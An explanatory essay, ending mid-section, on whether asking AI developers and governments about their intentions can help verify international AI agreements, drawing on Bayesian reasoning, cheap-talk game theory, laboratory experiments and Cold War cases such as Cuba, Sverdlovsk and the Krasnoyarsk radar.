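# Asking AI Developers and Governments About Their Intentions as a Means of Verification

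## What is asked, who answers, and what an answer can show

In AI governance, direct questioning means asking a government, a company or its staff what they are doing or plan to do, and using the answer as evidence. A typical question is "Do you plan to train a model larger than the agreed limit this year?" A government might put it to a rival government, a regulator to a company, or an inspector to an engineer. Direct questioning is part of the wider problem of how states and firms that distrust each other could keep an agreement about AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since restraint by one side could leave it at a disadvantage. Direct questioning does not require the technical tools for checking on a rival, many of which have not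 been built yet.

The agreement in the sample question is imaginary, but researchers have studied rules of that type in some detail. The limit would most likely be on compute, meaning the AI chips that developers use to train and run models and the processing done on those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a cap on training compute as one of its worked examples, partly because the size of a training run is sometimes used as a rough proxy for the model's risk. The party that asks is the questioner and the party that answers is the respondent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "Verifier" and "Prover" for the corresponding roles, though a Prover actively tries to show that it follows the rules, and a respondent may only be replying.

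### Intention, capability, conduct and verification

The sample question is about an intention, which is what an actor plans to do. Capability is what the actor can do, and conduct is what it has done. A company may have enough chips to break the limit and records showing that it never has, but neither fact shows what its managers have decided to do in the autumn. Intentions also differ from motives, a distinction that the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo draws in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how states assess their adversaries. A developer may badly want to get ahead of its competitors and still plan to stay under the limit.

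Intentions are hard to check because they can exist before anyone acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Donald Davidson, gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. A developer can likewise decide on a training run before it orders any chips. At that stage an inspector has no conduct to inspect and can do little besides ask the developer or read its internal papers.

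Some scholars doubt that outsiders can learn a powerful state's intentions at all. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) published responses to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, and international relations scholars still debate the question.

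Verification has a broad and a narrow sense. Harack and colleagues count any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement, which would include simply asking. The narrow sense, which is more useful here, is checking whether a claim is true or a rule is kept, using evidence the respondent does not fully control. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, groups arms control with finding out whether a child has brushed its teeth. A parent who asks the child gets only an answer, and begins to verify it by feeling whether the toothbrush is wet, although the child could have just held the brush under the tap.

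So a "no" to the sample question is about intention and does not by itself verify anything. It can still be useful if the respondent makes it specific and formal enough to count as a declaration, a statement that someone can later check against the facts.

### Four kinds of question

Much depends on what the question is about, because that decides whether anything could ever show the answer to be false.

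| Kind of question | Example | What could later prove the answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "How many AI chips do you operate, and where?" | An inspection that turns up chips missing from the list |
| Past conduct | "Did you train a model above the limit last year?" | Logs, power records or testimony that point to an undisclosed run |
| Plan | "Do you plan to train one this year?" | Budgets, chip orders or internal messages from the time of the answer |
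| Conditional plan | "Would you slow down if we did?" | The respondent's behaviour once the questioner has slowed down |

Answers about present facts are the easiest to test. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new technology, provided governments let them in. Answers about past conduct take more work to test. One method they describe is "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place. This method doesn't cover undeclared data centres, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared computing.

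Only evidence of what a respondent had decided when it answered can settle whether its answer about plans was true. Suppose a respondent says in January that it plans no oversized run, then starts one in September. It may have lied, or it may have changed its mind in June. If no run takes place, the January answer may still have been false, because the respondent may have planned a run and dropped it. For the purposes of an agreement, the September run is a breach whether or not the January answer was true.

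Answers about conditional plans are even harder to verify. If the condition never occurs, the answer is never tested. If the questioner does slow down, it learns whether the respondent meant what it said, but only after putting itself at a disadvantage. A questioner who asks only about plans can also miss conditional ones, even when the respondent is honest. Yarhi-Milo describes a class of "opportunistic" states, which do not actively seek change but may hold contingent plans to seize an opening when they expect to lose little by doing so. A developer like this can truthfully deny any plan to exceed the limit this year and still intend to exceed it as soon as a competitor does.

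### Who answers

The same question can travel by several channels, and each reaches a different person.

Leaders can ask one another, in person or over a dedicated line such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites that hotline as a benefit that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders value such contact highly. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents on three cases: British readings of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American readings of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Her findings fit best with the thesis that leaders rely on vivid personal impressions, even when the other side gave up nothing to create them, while intelligence services give priority to the adversary's weapons. She did not examine whether the leaders read their adversaries correctly, so their reliance on personal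 impressions is not evidence that those impressions are accurate.

A questionnaire puts the same written questions to many respondents and leaves a record of declarations that others can compare. A legal request compels an answer, with a penalty for refusing or misleading. In a staff interview, inspectors question people who work on AI systems, whereas in whistleblowing, staff come forward on their own initiative. Baker and colleagues list interviews among six possible layers of verification. They find interviews relatively simple and say they have precedents, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well people who are party to a violation can lie. An outside evaluator testing a model may also go through a checklist with the developer, asking which version it is, what training it has had, and whether it is the one customers will use.

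These people know different things. A head of government can state policy but may not know what is running in a particular data centre, while an engineer there may know that in detail but nothing about next year's budget.

### How an answer can mislead

The respondent may lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. This definition excludes much that should also worry a questioner. For example, a spokeswoman who does not know about a secret training run is not lying when she denies it, but her denial is still false.

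A speaker may also know the plan and be sincere, but lack authority over those who will act. A minister can promise restraint on behalf of companies the ministry does not control, and CSET points out that the private firms behind much AI innovation may have interests that conflict with those of their home countries. A chief executive can give an assurance that the board later overrules.

A respondent may also change course after answering. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick gives the example of the summer of 1962, when Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick argues that, whatever an analyst thought of Soviet honesty, no government's assurance binds it for ever: "Governments do make new decisions and reconsider old ones." An answer about current policy therefore loses value over time, and a denial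 given in January is much weaker evidence by December.

Vague wording can mislead without anyone lying, being ignorant or changing their mind. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made to deceive. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that her former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. A developer could palter by replying that its next commercial model will stay well under the limit, while it trains a larger one for internal use.

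The sample question is ambiguous enough to allow this. It leaves unclear whether the limit covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, or the later phases as well. It also leaves unclear whether a run split between sites counts as one run. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several modest clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large run together. A respondent who picks the convenient reading can answer no with a clear conscience. Tighter wording removes that option, so a respondent who still wants to deceive has to say something that records could contradict.

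### How far an answer should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising an estimate when new evidence comes in. Zlotnick gives it in its simplest form:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, the odds that a hypothesis is true before the evidence arrives, and R is the revised odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Zlotnick explains the ratio with poker chips in a companion article, *A Theorem for Prediction*. One box holds 60% red chips and another holds 40%. A gambler draws a red chip from one of them without knowing which box it is. The chance of drawing red was 0.6 with the first box and 0.4 with the second, so the ratio is 3 to 2, and his even prior odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the first box.

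Now suppose the questioner thinks there is a 40% chance that the respondent has a secret large training run under way. An innocent respondent always says no, and a guilty one says no 95% of the time. The respondent says no.

Among 100 such respondents, all 60 innocent ones say no. Of the 40 guilty ones, 38 say no and two admit guilt. The guilty therefore account for 38 of the 98 denials, or 38.8%. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of 0.95 gives the same probability. Even when the questioner asks the most important question available, a denial lowers the probability of guilt by only 1.2 percentage points, from 40%.

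If guilty respondents instead admitted it half the time, 20 of the 40 would say no, the denials would number 80, and the chance of guilt after a "no" would fall to 25%. The chance falls because guilty respondents deny it less often, which is why the incentives that lead them to deny matter so much. If guilty and innocent respondents are equally likely to say no, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the answer gives no evidence either way. A statement that costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked is usually called cheap talk. A costly signal, which would cost an insincere actor more than a sincere one, moves the ratio away from 1.

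The 95% includes answers that are not lies, such as those from the spokeswoman who did not know and the lawyer who found a convenient reading of "limit". Better lie detection would therefore reduce only part of it, and clearer wording or a better-informed respondent might reduce it as much. For the same reason, the questioner should treat the evidence as "the respondent said no", which is certain, and not as "there is no run", which is in doubt. Zlotnick recommends treating propaganda this way, by asking why someone would make the statement under each hypothesis and setting aside whether it is true.

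Asking again adds less evidence than asking the first time, because a respondent who has lied once will normally repeat the lie. Ten independent denials, each with a ratio of 0.95, would bring the 40% down to about 28.5%, but repeated denials from one respondent are not independent and would lower it less. Zlotnick reports that in the CIA's 1967 trial of the method, analysts counted broadcasts on a single propaganda theme as one item of evidence. Ten copies of one denial should also count as one item.

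A refusal to answer is also evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a regime could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. How much a refusal shows again depends on how often innocent respondents refuse, and AI developers have honest reasons for secrecy. Suppose 20% of innocent respondents and 30% of guilty ones decline to answer. The ratio is then 1.5, and a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 40% to 50%. This is a much larger change than the denial produced, but it is far from proof.

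The 1967 trial also suggests how much many pieces of weak evidence can do together. The analysts reworked the 1962 reports on Cuba, starting from odds of ten to one against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles there. Many items hardly changed the odds. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow, for example, received a ratio of 1 to 1.2. Even so, the odds against shortened to three to one by mid-September and to about even by the end of the first week of October. Zlotnick cautioned that the evidence touched on few separate subjects, so the starting odds, which may rest largely on intuition, still heavily influenced the result. With a single denial, the result depends almost entirely on the starting odds. A colleague who began at 10% instead of 40% would end at 9.5% after hearing the same "no", and the two of them would disagree about as much as before.

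## Why a rival's unsupported answer may carry little information

The worked example of the secret training run assumed that guilty respondents deny it 95% of the time, but nothing so far explains why that figure should be so high. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly exactly when a deceiver will give the same answer as an honest respondent, mostly by studying wars, wages and cartels.

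### Why governments cannot simply ask one another

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. He argues that ignorance of the other side's strength or resolve cannot be the whole explanation, because each side could ask. In 1914, for example, German leaders could have asked the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

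Fearon argues that leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight, and often gain by misrepresenting it. A government may exaggerate its resolve to deter a challenge or win a concession. It may also hide its strength to preserve the advantage of a first strike, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor. The other side knows about these motives and discounts what it hears.

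Fearon makes the point with a small model. State A decides how much of a disputed territory to seize, and state B then either fights or gives way. A does not know how much B wants to avoid a war. Before A decides, B can make an announcement, which by itself harms neither side. If A seized less whenever B called the territory vital, B would call it vital even if it had no intention of fighting, so A would learn nothing. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing its own part alone. In any equilibrium where A does not choose at random how much to seize, A seizes the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

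The July crisis of 1914 shows how this can hurt an honest speaker. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have used much the same words if it had been bluffing, and they had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

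Asking a question can also reveal something about the asker. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking Britain pointed questions because he did not want to reveal how firmly Germany backed Austria's plans. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore have seen the need for a stronger warning only on 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down. Similarly, a government that asks a rival "Would you slow down if we did?" hints that it is thinking of slowing down.

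Fearon's other case, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, is about capability. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan would probably have gained by correcting the Russians, who might then have offered better terms. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining in detail how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely. An AI developer is in a similar position if its lead rests on a training method that competitors could copy once they knew of it.

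Fearon's second explanation for war is what he calls a commitment problem, where a state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain that it would later gain by breaking. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of his explanations to states competing to build artificial superintelligence, and its author thinks commitment problems matter more. If so, even an honest answer about this year's plans might not reassure a rival, who would still have to worry about what the respondent will do once it is ahead.

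### Why an AI developer might understate its plans, or overstate them

The motives Fearon describes apply readily to AI. A developer planning a very large training run has several reasons to understate its size. A regulator who expects a small run will probably look less closely. A competitor who hears of a large one may bring forward its own, and a foreign government may try to cut off the supply of chips. A state that admits to an ambitious programme likewise gives its rivals a reason to match it.

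Other listeners reward exaggeration. Investors want to back the company that will lead, and engineers often want to work there. A developer may also exaggerate its progress in the hope that competitors will give up or that its own government will find it land and electricity. A state may do so for the reason Fearon gives, which is to deter others from challenging it.

The questioner should therefore consider which way this respondent would want to mislead this particular listener. When a regulator asks the sample question, a developer with something to hide will want to say no. A developer that plans nothing above the limit is unlikely to say yes, because that invites trouble, so the regulator can give a yes a good deal of weight. Investors face the opposite incentive, so a claim that the company plans a large run is suspect, and an admission that it can't afford one is probably true.

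A public answer reaches all these listeners at once, so the questioner may be unable to tell which motive shaped the answer, and therefore whether to adjust the figure up or down. Many developers with a motive to mislead may still tell the truth, but a questioner who has only the answer cannot tell which ones did.

### What a respondent with a moderate bias can convey

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a firm, Rayco, that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally would be bored by the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed by the demanding one when it is low, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance, she will claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing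 from her claim. In the extreme case where one side's gain is always the other's loss, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that talking leaves neither side better or worse off.

Many respondents fall in between, and would like the questioner to be a little wrong but not wildly wrong. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a respondent can credibly say. In their model, a sender knows a quantity that is hidden from a receiver and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message affects their payoffs only through that action. Both want a higher action when the hidden quantity is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. In the simplest version, the gap is a fixed amount, the bias *b*, which both sides know.

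Suppose a developer must tell a government how much electricity its planned training runs will need. Put the need, *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The government hears the developer's message and reserves an amount *y*. It wants *y* to equal *t*, because too little would stop the work and too much would go to waste. The developer wants a safety margin, so its ideal amount is *t* + *b*. The payoffs are:

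government: −(*y* − *t*)²

developer: −(*y* − *t* − *b*)²

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) use the same payoffs for a manager who likes running a large firm and so wants more investment than the shareholders do.

Suppose *b* is 0.05. If the government believes whatever figure it hears, a developer that needs 0.50 will say 0.55. Once the government learns to subtract 0.05, the developer will say 0.60, and the figures will keep rising without becoming reliable. But Farrell and Rabin point out that a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the government recognises only a few broad messages, the developer's choice among them can be credible, because the next one up may exaggerate its need by more than it wants.

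So let the developer say only "small", "medium" or "large", with each word covering a band of needs. On hearing a word, the government does best to reserve the midpoint of that band. A developer whose need lies exactly on the border between two bands must be indifferent between the two words, or else developers near the border would switch. Its ideal amount must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the borders are *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, this means:

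*tᵢ* + *b* = ½ × [(*tᵢ*₋₁ + *tᵢ*)/2 + (*tᵢ* + *tᵢ*₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to:

(*tᵢ*₊₁ − *tᵢ*) = (*tᵢ* − *tᵢ*₋₁) + 4*b*

Each band is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 here. Three bands of width *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.133 and the borders lie at about 0.133 and 0.467. With four bands, the additions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 alone would total 1.2, so this developer can have at most three credible messages.

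The government responds to the three words by reserving about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A developer that needs 0.10 but would ideally get 0.15 truthfully says "small", because that leaves it 0.083 below its ideal amount, while "medium" would put it 0.15 above.

These three words remove about 81% of the government's initial uncertainty, measured by its average squared error. The benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows. At *b* = 0.2, only two messages are possible, with a border at 0.1, and they remove 27%. At 0.25 or above, the lower band disappears and the developer can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that messages take this banded form under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

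With the sample question, the bias usually runs downwards, because the developer wants a little less scrutiny than the regulator would choose if it knew the plan. A downward bias of 0.05 reverses the scale, moving the borders to about 0.533 and 0.867. The narrow band is now at the top, so if the developer admits to a very large run, the regulator can place the plan within a small range. But "small" covers more than half the scale, so if the agreed limit were 0.4, a regulator who heard "small" could not tell whether the plan was above or below the limit.

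Someone questioning an AI developer or government can't count on knowing *b*. A company's wish to avoid scrutiny may be slight one year and overwhelming the next, and its investors may press it to do the opposite. The model also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them meaningful. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave like this. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

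A questioner may be able to reduce the bias by changing the question. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the theory, describes conditions under which a sender can credibly rank two quantities even though it could not credibly give the size of either. Ranking one project higher means ranking the other lower, so a sender cannot exaggerate both. A regulator might therefore learn more by asking which of two planned runs is larger than by asking how large each one is. Asking two people who both know the facts can also help. If their biases are small enough, the questioner can respond to any disagreement in a way that neither wants, so honesty is the best choice for both. The model assumes that each pursues his own interests, which is doubtful for two executives who have prepared their answers with the same lawyer.

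This conclusion about unsupported answers changes if respondents can prove what they say and cannot lie. In the standard case, the respondent with the best news proves it, then the one with the next best news does the same to avoid being mistaken for those with worse news, and so on down the line. *Signaling Games* illustrates the limit of such proofs with a pianist, who can show that she plays at least this well but not that she can play no better, since she may be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a developer can show a visitor that it has at least 50,000 chips, but answering the sample question requires proof that there is no larger run anywhere, which the developer cannot demonstrate alone.

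### A promise that a racer would also make

The developer's need for electricity was a fact before anybody spoke. A plan may still depend on what the other side says and does, and this creates a further problem for questions about intentions. The game theorist Robert Aumann described it in 1990. Farrell and Rabin tell his example as a story about two hunters, but it fits two AI developers just as well. Each must choose between restraint and racing, and in each cell A's payoff comes first:

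| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both developers do best if both show restraint. If B shows restraint, A gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by racing. But a developer that shows restraint alone gets nothing. If A thinks that B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 9*p* to A and racing is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/8, so a developer that is 80% sure its rival will show restraint should still race.

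Suppose B says, "I will restrain." If B means it, B wants A to believe it, because mutual restraint gives B 9, while B gets 0 if it restrains and a mistrustful A races. If B intends to race, B still wants A to believe it, because racing gives B 8 if A restrains and only 7 if A also races. Since B would say the same thing either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and A should be no more confident than before that B will restrain. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to restrain conveys no information about what A and B will do.

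If A starts at even odds, the promise would need a likelihood ratio of at least 7 to bring A to the 7/8 threshold, which is odds of 7 to 1. Developers that intend to race would therefore have to make the promise at most one-seventh as often as developers that intend to show restraint.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but doubt the conclusion. They call a statement about intentions "self-committing" if being believed would give the speaker a reason to carry it out, and "self-signaling" if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. If you tell a friend which restaurant you are going to because you want to eat together, your statement is both. "I will restrain" is only self-committing. Farrell and Rabin still suspect that talk would help two players a good deal in reaching the better outcome. They have a point, because a developer that expects its rival to believe the promise does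 better by keeping it. In this game the promise is dangerous mainly when the speaker does not expect to be believed or has already decided to race.

This reply depends heavily on the 8 in the table. If a lone racer got 10 instead, it would prefer to race no matter what its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise would fail both tests. Someone who thinks the first company to build a very powerful system will keep a lasting advantage will probably put the figure above 9, while someone who thinks an uncontrolled race also endangers the winner will put it lower. The developers may disagree about this, and neither can see the other's figure.

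### Testing the argument with students

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), the economist Gary Charness tested Aumann's claim in a laboratory. The 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them undergraduates, played for money and earned about $10 each on average. Each session had ten rounds, with players randomly paired anew each round. In most versions, one player in each pair marked a slip reading "I intend to play" A or B, and the other saw it before choosing. B was the cooperative move, corresponding to restraint. Charness used three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten.

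He also ran the game without messages, and once with the order reversed, so that senders wrote down their move before filling in the slip. As a control, he let players exchange the same kind of message in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Version | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that senders kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 16% |
| Message first, then move | 95% | 94% | 86% |
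| Move first, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The second row suggests that such promises can convey information. A single written sentence raised mutual cooperation from 16% to 86%, and receivers who trusted it earned more than they would have by disbelieving it. With Aumann's own payoffs, however, the margin was thin. The 18 students who played that version kept 79 of their 89 promises to cooperate, or 88.8%, just above the 87.5% needed for trust to be the better policy. If they had broken two more, receivers would have done better to disbelieve them.

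In the prisoner's dilemma control, where the payoffs rewarded lying, students kept seven of their 71 promises to cooperate, and most receivers expected them to lie. This rules out the explanation that students feel bound by what they write.

When senders moved first, two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating almost completely, and two remained mixed. Charness could not distinguish this version from the one without messages on his most cautious statistical test. He saw no obvious theoretical reason why the order should matter, though the economist Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that it might. Charness guessed that players who know the move is already fixed think harder about why the sender would send such a message.

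Talk was less effective in another experiment, reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), in which both players sent messages and the payoffs had the same 7/8 threshold. Charness reports that 81% of messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. Even after both had promised, players cooperated only half the time, far too rarely to make trust worthwhile. Clark and colleagues took this as support for Aumann. When Charness tried their payoffs in Barcelona with a written message from one player, 84% of pairs cooperated, so the form of the messages or the choice of participants may explain some of the difference.

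The result about timing is probably the most useful one for a regulator or a rival. A developer that answers before it has ordered the chips, hired the staff and promised investors a product resembles the student who writes the message and then decides, while one that has already done these things resembles the student who moved first. The questioner should therefore ask early and try to find out how far the decision has gone. The high rate of kept promises is harder to apply to AI developers or governments. The students knew the payoffs exactly, knew that their partners had the same ones, and could lose only about half a dollar by trusting the wrong person. Two AI developers, or two governments, would know none of the payoffs for certain and could lose far more.

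### When respondents have a reputation to protect

Charness kept reputation out of the experiment by reshuffling the pairs. Real governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly, and Fearon allows that costless statements can carry information if the parties expect enough similar dealings in future. Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates how many are enough. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7 points, mutual defection gives each 6, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 8. If the victim never cooperates again, cheating gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so it benefits the cheat only if they expect, on average, less than one further round.

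Dealings between a national regulator and a developer can easily meet this condition. The regulator will return with more questions next year, and a company caught lying can expect closer supervision for a long time. Rival states or companies racing for a decisive lead may not meet it. Fearon compares their situation to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not help them, because whoever is shot will not be there for the next round. A developer that believes this year's model will settle the competition has the same reason to discount the future, even if that belief is wrong.

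A developer that denies a secret training run loses credibility only if someone eventually finds out, and may even gain some if nobody does. The kind of reputation matters too. Fearon notes that a state may fight a costly war to look tough to others, and a government that wants to look tough may exaggerate its readiness to race. According to *Signaling Games*, a concern for reputation can make messages more or less informative, depending on the situation.

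### Private statements between governments

Diplomats put a lot of effort into private conversations, which would be odd if unsupported statements never told the other side anything. Fearon himself notes that such statements, known as cheap talk, can matter in some kinds of bargaining. *Signaling Games* describes one example, a model by the economist Steven Matthews in which one party proposes terms and the other can veto them. Only the second party knows which terms it would most prefer, and it may speak before the proposal. In the informative equilibrium, it can convey only one of two things. It can indicate that the proposer's favourite terms are acceptable, in which case the proposer offers them and gets agreement. Or it can indicate that it wants something different, in which case the proposer offers a compromise that the second party may still reject.

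The message is believable because the speaker doesn't always want the same response. A party that is content with the proposer's terms doesn't want to change them. Two governments negotiating a limit on training compute could use private talks this way to learn whether a proposed limit is roughly acceptable before either makes it public. This would work only if both wanted an agreement and each was free to walk away.

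A private threat can be informative for a related reason. Suppose one government tells another, "If you build that system, we will race." The listener may back down, or it may speed up and guard its work more closely. A government that dreads a race may therefore prefer to say nothing, while one that is ready to race has less to fear from making the threat. So the threat is some evidence of readiness, provided that both sides think provocation is a real danger.

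Privacy helps much less with the sample question, because it asks for reassurance. Almost any respondent, whether it plans to stay under the limit or exceed it, would like its rival to relax, and would like this just as much in private.

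## What happened when governments were asked about weapons programmes

Governments have often told rivals that they had no forbidden weapons. In a few cases, historians could check the answer against archives, inspections or later confessions. Most of these answers were about what a government had or had done, which is easier to check than what it plans to do, yet some false ones were not exposed for years.

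### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 18 October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave President Kennedy an unprompted private reassurance about Cuba. According to the American record, the JFK Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962), Gromyko read from a prepared text and stated, on instruction, that Soviet help served only Cuba's defence and economy. He stressed the word "defensive" and added that Moscow would never have given any other kind of help.

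Kennedy had learned two days earlier that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, according to the CWIHP Bulletin, a journal of Cold War documents. He did not tell Gromyko this, but said that the United States presumed the weapons to be defensive and read out part of his public statement of 4 September. Gromyko had nothing to add. In that statement, according to the JFK Library, Kennedy had threatened the "gravest consequences" if significant Soviet offensive weapons reached Cuba.

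Kennedy learned nothing new about the missiles from the conversation, but he did find out what the Soviet government would say about them to his face. He could judge the answer only because he had the photographs. "Defensive" describes a purpose, and a Soviet diplomat could have argued that missiles meant to deter an American invasion were defensive. Kennedy never asked directly whether there were ballistic missiles in Cuba. That question would have been much harder for Gromyko to evade, but it would also have hinted at what the Americans knew.

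Kennedy's own statements about his intentions were not much more reliable. He told Gromyko that the United States had no intention of invading Cuba and planned no blockade. By then, according to the JFK Library, he and his advisers were weighing only two options, a blockade and an invasion. His statement may have been literally true, since he had not yet chosen either. Within a week, American warships were blockading the island. A respondent who is still deciding can truthfully deny having a plan, but the denial does little to predict what they will do.

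### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979 to 1992

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed scores of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory working on germ weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids. When they accused Moscow of breaking the convention, Soviet officials answered that the victims had eaten tainted meat. "A Germ of Lying", an article published by the state news agency Tass on 24 March 1980, treated the American charge as a plot to speed up the arms race. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the article as typical of the Soviet replies.

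The Soviet answer was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence for the accusation was thin. The United States had also lost credibility by charging in 1981 that communist forces in Asia were using "yellow rain" toxins. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* calls those allegations widely discredited, and names the Harvard researcher Matthew Meselson among the American scientists inclined to believe the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk. In 1988 a Soviet scientist, Pyotr Burgasov, flew to the United States and presented autopsy records and photographs of the victims. But people had gone on dying for about two months, which fitted the Soviet account badly because the authorities could have dealt with bad meat quickly.

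President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that military researchers had caused the 1979 anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk. Meselson led investigations in the city in 1992 and 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues report in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line further south, and the wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter.

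The government maintained its false answer for 13 years, and for part of that time it supported the answer with documents it had selected. A map of where the dead had been did more to settle the matter than autopsies could. A questioner who receives supporting records should also ask for records that the respondent did not select.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk, 1983 to 1989

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside a country could help direct a nationwide defence. The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

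The United States complained about the radar repeatedly, in the commission that the treaty had set up for this purpose and through other diplomatic channels. A U.S. government (1988) statement says that by August 1988 it had been doing so for more than five years. Soviet officials answered that the radar tracked objects in space. They later proposed turning the site into an international space centre, with visits by foreign experts.

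Kremlin papers show that at least some officials knew the radar violated the treaty. In a note of 24 December 1986, published in translation by the National Security Archive, the Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards. He also recorded that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space and disputed them. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take members of Congress and journalists to the site in September 1987, where they took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. But the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 the chief Soviet arms control expert was still telling reporters about "space objects".

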